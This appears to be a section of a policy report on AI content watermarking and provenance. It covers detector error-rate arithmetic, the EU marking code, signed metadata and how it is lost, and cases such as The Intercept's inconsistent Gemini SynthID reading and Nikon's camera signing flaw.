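The Code's goals of tolerating edits and detecting forgery conflict. A picture should still test as marked after someone blurs a face, yet the detector should recognise when someone has used a mark to misrepresent the picture's origin. A watermark that survives a blurred face may also survive a swapped one. The two layers help while the file keeps its metadata, because any edit breaks the signature's match and the watermark still shows that AI was involved. Once someone strips the metadata, only the watermark remains, and a forger can exploit its tolerance of edits.

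### Is a marking duty worth having?

The best argument for a duty to mark AI content is that it can be useful without stopping deceivers. Most people get AI content from a small number of large services, and many of those have signed the Code. Suppose a social network receives 100,000 AI pictures a day, 80 per cent come from services that mark their output, and 95 per cent of those marks survive. The network can then label 76,000 pictures automatically. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues make a similar point about filtering training data.

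The European Commission defends the duty on broader grounds. It expects marks to reduce deception and fraud, and to help people make informed decisions about what they see. The evidence is better for informed decisions than for reducing deception and fraud, since people who commit fraud have the strongest reason to avoid marks.

Critics fear that marks will give people false confidence. In the example, the 24,000 pictures without a label would include nearly all those from people who tried to avoid one. Viewers used to labels might trust these unlabeled pictures more than before. Kherraz warns that forged marks could destroy public trust in watermarks, and Tamim and Khan argue that watermark results are not yet fit to serve as forensic evidence.

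Marking also has drawbacks for honest users that deceivers avoid. Gruber objects to any loss of clarity or quality for the sake of a hidden mark. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check whether a provider uses its marks to identify customers. The Commission's guidelines partly address this concern by telling providers not to process information about the content's creator for marking or detection, but customers still have to trust providers to comply.

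On balance, the case for requiring marks is strong for pictures, where marks survive ordinary sharing and the public can test for them. It is weaker for text, where rewording removes most marks and few people can use a detector. It would be easier to prevent false confidence in marks if companies published how often they fail. WITNESS asked for signatories to publish summaries of their test results. The final Code lets regulators demand a signatory's compliance documents and access to its detector, but it gives the public no right to see the error rates.

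## What can be concluded when a mark is found, or is missing?

When a well-calibrated detector finds a mark, an AI service has very probably handled the content, but the service may have made all of it or only changed it. When the detector finds nothing, the content may still come from AI. How likely that is depends on how many AI systems add marks the detector can read, and on whether somebody wanted to avoid a mark.

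### How often a positive result is right

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, and AI wrote 5 per cent of them. A detector finds 90 per cent of AI essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. It will flag 45 of the 50 AI essays and about 9.5 of the 950 human ones, so a positive result is right 45 times in 54.5, or about 83 per cent of the time. In general,

chance that a flagged essay is AI-written = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

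where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false alarm rate, and *b* is the base rate, the share of all the essays that AI wrote. This table shows how the answer changes:

| Base rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 50% | 90% | 1% | 99% |

When a detector has a 1 per cent false alarm rate, a flagged essay is 99 per cent certain to be AI-written only if about half the class used AI. A teacher who hears only the false alarm rate may assume that certainty for any class. In the third row, most cheats reword their essays first, so the detector catches fewer of them but flags just as many honest students. The detection rate must also include AI-written essays from companies whose marks this detector can't read, which lowers it further.

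Platforms have the opposite problem, because their detectors can have very low false alarm rates but must test enormous numbers of files. Google counts more than 180 billion items with SynthID marks, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). At one false alarm in a million, a platform that scans a billion unmarked files will wrongly flag 1,000 of them. If it also finds 95 million marked files, almost every flag is right, and automatic labels make sense. Automatic penalties would be harder to defend, since the people who posted those 1,000 files would have to prove the detector wrong.

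### How much a missing mark tells you

Suppose half of all images are AI-made, and 60 per cent of those carry a mark that the detector can read. Of 100 images, 30 will test as marked. The other 70 include 20 AI images, so an image that tests as unmarked still has about a 29 per cent chance of being AI-made. That is lower than the original 50 per cent, but too high to conclude that the image is genuine.

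The 60 per cent figure describes AI images in general, and the share will be lower among deliberate fakes. If only 10 per cent of such fakes carry a readable mark, and half of the suspicious pictures that reach a newsroom are fakes, then an unmarked picture has a 47 per cent chance of being AI-made, barely below the 50 per cent chance before the test.

RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) argues that a missing mark rules out only unaltered AI output. But it can't rule out even that while some generators add no mark. Anthropic lists several innocent reasons why Claude's text may test as unmarked, including that someone mixed it into other writing or that an older model wrote it before marking began.

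### What a correct positive leaves open

Much writing is partly human and partly AI-written, but the arithmetic so far treats every essay as one or the other. Anthropic says its mark cannot be used to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Someone who writes a report in Polish and asks Claude to translate or summarise it in English will get marked text, even though the research and argument are their own. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) notes that quoting Claude may also carry the mark into a person's own document.

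*Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp, 2026) presents an argument about academic publishing that Earp made with three colleagues. They say that even with a perfect detector, the presence of AI-influenced text may correlate poorly with how much a person contributed intellectually. A scientist who runs an experiment for two years and has Claude write up the notes will submit marked text, while someone who asks Claude for an idea and writes it up by hand will submit unmarked text. A journal that used the watermark to judge who did the thinking would be wrong in both cases.

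The same uncertainty affects pictures, because Google's detector reports that a file was "made or edited" with AI. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that the detector gave this result for five images shared by politicians, although the people who posted them denied using AI. Google then updated the tool. If the false alarm rate is one in a million, chance is an unlikely explanation, because Full Fact would have had to test about five million unmarked pictures to expect five false alarms. A fault in the tool, or an AI edit that the posters didn't know about, would better explain the results.

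### The teacher

A flagged essay may be a false positive, or the student may have used AI innocently. Testing a second essay from the same student helps rule out a false positive. If the two results are independent, and the student started with the 5 per cent probability in the example, a second positive raises the probability that AI produced the text from 83 to 99.8 per cent. Repeated positives can't show whether the student broke a rule, because a student who drafts in another language and always has Claude translate would also test positive every time.

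Drafts, notes and a conversation about the essay can help settle that. The school also needs a rule on which uses of AI it allows. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, in Monash Lens, expresses the worry that people will treat a watermark as a clear sign of wrongdoing, while technically skilled users find it even easier to escape suspicion. The tests of rewording support the worry about skilled users.

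Few teachers can run such a test. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the first of the main text marks, said he was "gratified" that the EU's law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*).

### The news desk

In January 2026 The Intercept published a story based partly on a watermark reading that it could not reproduce. The White House had posted a picture of an activist, Nekima Levy Armstrong, crying during her arrest, less than an hour after the homeland security secretary posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how the site asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to check for SynthID. Gemini's output indicated marks in the crying picture and in a cropped copy of it, and The Intercept reported that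 someone had used Google's AI to alter the photograph.

After publication, the journalists repeated the test twice. The first time, Gemini described the crying picture as an authentic photograph and did not mention SynthID. The second time, it reported that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google's AI. Google said its staff could not replicate the original result and never explained why the results differed.

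The main claim, that the picture was doctored, did not depend on the detector. The journalists had the earlier version, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, said she had not cried. The White House did not dispute the alteration. Only the claim about whose software had made the alteration remained in doubt.

In July a fact-checker at Lead Stories found another fault in Gemini. When someone checked several files in one chat, Gemini repeated the first file's result for all the others (Schenk, 2026, *Warning*). Google fixed this within days of the report. The fault does not clearly explain The Intercept's results, but both cases show that a watermark's published false alarm rate doesn't cover mistakes by a chatbot that relays the result. OpenAI's detector avoids that risk because it is a separate website.

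Other newsrooms have used watermarks successfully. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes identified a SynthID mark in a viral picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The mark had survived screenshots and reposting on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. In September, Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) cited a watermark as its basis for concluding that the picture of Britain's home secretary was made with OpenAI's tools.

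A second kind of evidence makes such verdicts much more reliable. People shared a picture of a huge crowd as a photograph of a march in London on 16 May. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that the picture contains a SynthID mark and had been online since at least February. The earlier date would prove the caption false even if the detector had made a mistake.

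### The court

A court needs to know how an item became suspect before it can weigh a positive result. Suppose a company searches ten million documents for one that an employee wrote with AI against its rules. At a false alarm rate of one in a million, it should expect about ten false alarms as well as the document it is looking for. Each flagged document therefore has about a 9 per cent chance of being the right one. A lawyer who told the jury that the odds against a mistake were a million to one would badly mislead them.

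If investigators had good reason to suspect one document before they tested it, the same positive result would be very strong evidence that it carries the mark. The court would still have to decide whether the mark got there by forgery, translation or editing. It would also need the error rates for text of that length and kind, and a record of exactly which file the examiner tested. The signed test record that the EU's Code makes available on request would help identify that file.

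### How signed metadata works and gets lost

Signed metadata can answer some of the questions that a watermark leaves open, because it has room for details. A Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database lists some of them: the camera model, the editing software, or the AI system that generated the file. The system, called Content Credentials, works roughly as follows:

1. A camera or AI service writes a record of what it did and adds a hash of the picture.
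2. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
3. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and checks that it trusts the certificate.

If all three checks succeed, nobody has changed the picture or the record since the signer signed them. The record could still be false if the signer made a mistake or somebody tricked the device.

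Uploading a picture to a social platform can also remove the record, as screenshots and re-saving do. The marketing site Make Influence says most large platforms remove the metadata when they compress an upload, even when they have just used it to add their own label. Someone who downloads the picture from the platform then has no record to check.

In March 2026 the news site Indicator published an audit of whether platforms pass the information on. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent. Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025, which used 516 posts.

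Some labels went missing because companies record that content is AI-generated in different places. According to the IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, Meta's AI tool records this in one standard metadata field, which Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google record it in signed Content Credentials instead.

If half the pictures on each platform were AI-made, about 25 per cent of unlabelled pictures on LinkedIn and 46 per cent on Instagram would be AI-made. The real figures are probably higher, because Indicator used only large services that had promised to mark their output.

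Advertisers also seldom disclose AI use themselves. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Resemble AI, which sells detection tools, flagged AI media in 3,379 advertising files on Facebook and Instagram, and that only two disclosed it. About 37,000 files were tested, so one in 11 was flagged. If the tools had a 1 per cent false alarm rate, about 340 of the flags would be wrong, but disclosure would still be rare among the rest.

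A reader who goes to the AI company instead may not get an answer either. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 providers of AI images, video and audio and found that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the other six providers, only one had a detector that identified every image from its own company's tool. The tests took place just after the new laws began to apply and two months before Google opened its website.

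### A camera that signed a fake

Nikon (2025) announced on 27 August 2025 that its Z6III camera could now sign photographs as they were taken. Within about a week, a photographer named Adam Horshack found a flaw. The camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, would include a picture from a camera without the signing feature and sign the result, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains. Horshack later used the flaw to obtain a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

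The camera signed something it should have rejected, even though nobody had broken the cryptography. The person holding it had as much time as they wanted to look for such a mistake. The makers of music and film players had the same problem when they put watermark detectors in their customers' hands.

Nikon apologised and suspended the service, in a statement quoted by RedShark News. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) says the suspension only stopped more users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Revocation works only if the software that checks a picture also checks for revocation, and heise online's *Photo news* found that other checking sites still accepted the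 false pictures. Software that does check for revocation will also reject genuine photographs signed with the same certificates.

### Logs, fingerprints and signatures at capture

A provider can also keep its own record of everything its system produces. The record can store hashes, which match only exact copies, or fingerprints, which are summaries that change little when someone crops or compresses a file and so can also match edited copies. Users can't delete this record, and a forger who adds a mark to a genuine photograph doesn't add the photograph to it.

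Matching that tolerates edits is more likely to produce a false match when the log is large. If a provider compares a photograph with 180 billion stored fingerprints and wants at most one false match per thousand photographs, each comparison can be wrong only about once in 180 trillion times. Stricter matching makes that rate easier to achieve but misses more edited copies.

Storing the outputs themselves would expose private conversations. Fingerprints reveal less, but anyone who has both the log and a particular picture can confirm that the service made it. If the log includes account names, they can also see which account it was made for.

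Signing at capture, which Nikon attempted and Kherraz recommends, provides evidence that a recording is genuine. If someone forges an AI mark on a photograph, the signed original can help the photographer rebut it. But someone can still photograph a screen that shows an AI picture and get a valid signature, because the camera did take that photograph. The signature may also identify the camera or its owner, which could endanger someone who films police violence.

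A missing capture signature is very weak evidence that a picture is AI-made while few cameras sign their pictures. If half of all pictures are genuine and half are AI-made, and the only signed pictures are one in 50 of the genuine ones, then 50.5 per cent of unsigned pictures are AI-made, compared with 50 per cent of all pictures.

| Evidence | Against removal | Against forgery | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
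| Watermark | Often survives screenshots, but not a capable attacker | Possible, especially with access to the embedder | Low unless it carries an identity |
| Signed metadata from an AI service | Lost in a screenshot | Needs the signing key or a fault in the service | Depends on what the record contains |
| Log or fingerprint | Nobody outside can delete it, but heavy changes prevent a match | Outsiders can add an item only through the service | High, since it covers all users |
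| Signature at capture | Lost in a screenshot | Needs the key, a fault in the camera, or a photographed screen | Can reveal the device or its owner |

### When two kinds of evidence agree or conflict

A European Commission study of marks for pictures and video (2026) found that every choice involves trade-offs between effectiveness, privacy, cost and other needs. Combining methods can reduce errors. Suppose a watermark detector and a fingerprint search each find 90 per cent of a provider's pictures and wrongly flag one in a thousand other pictures. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree reduces false alarms to one in a million but finds only 81 per cent of the provider's pictures. Accepting either result finds 99 per cent but raises false alarms to nearly two in a thousand.

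An attacker can make the errors coincide. Redrawing a picture may damage its watermark and its fingerprint together, and both searches will then fail.

RAND asked in 2024 how people should interpret several marks on one item. This is difficult when a picture has both a valid camera signature and an AI watermark. Someone may have photographed a screen, the camera may have a flaw like Nikon's, or the watermark may be forged or a false alarm. If Horshack's pug had come from a generator that adds a watermark, the conflict could have exposed the false signature. But if someone added a forged watermark to a genuine photograph, the same conflict would cast doubt on an honest photographer. Neither result can show which one is wrong, so a checker should report both and ask for the original file and the pictures taken just before and after it.
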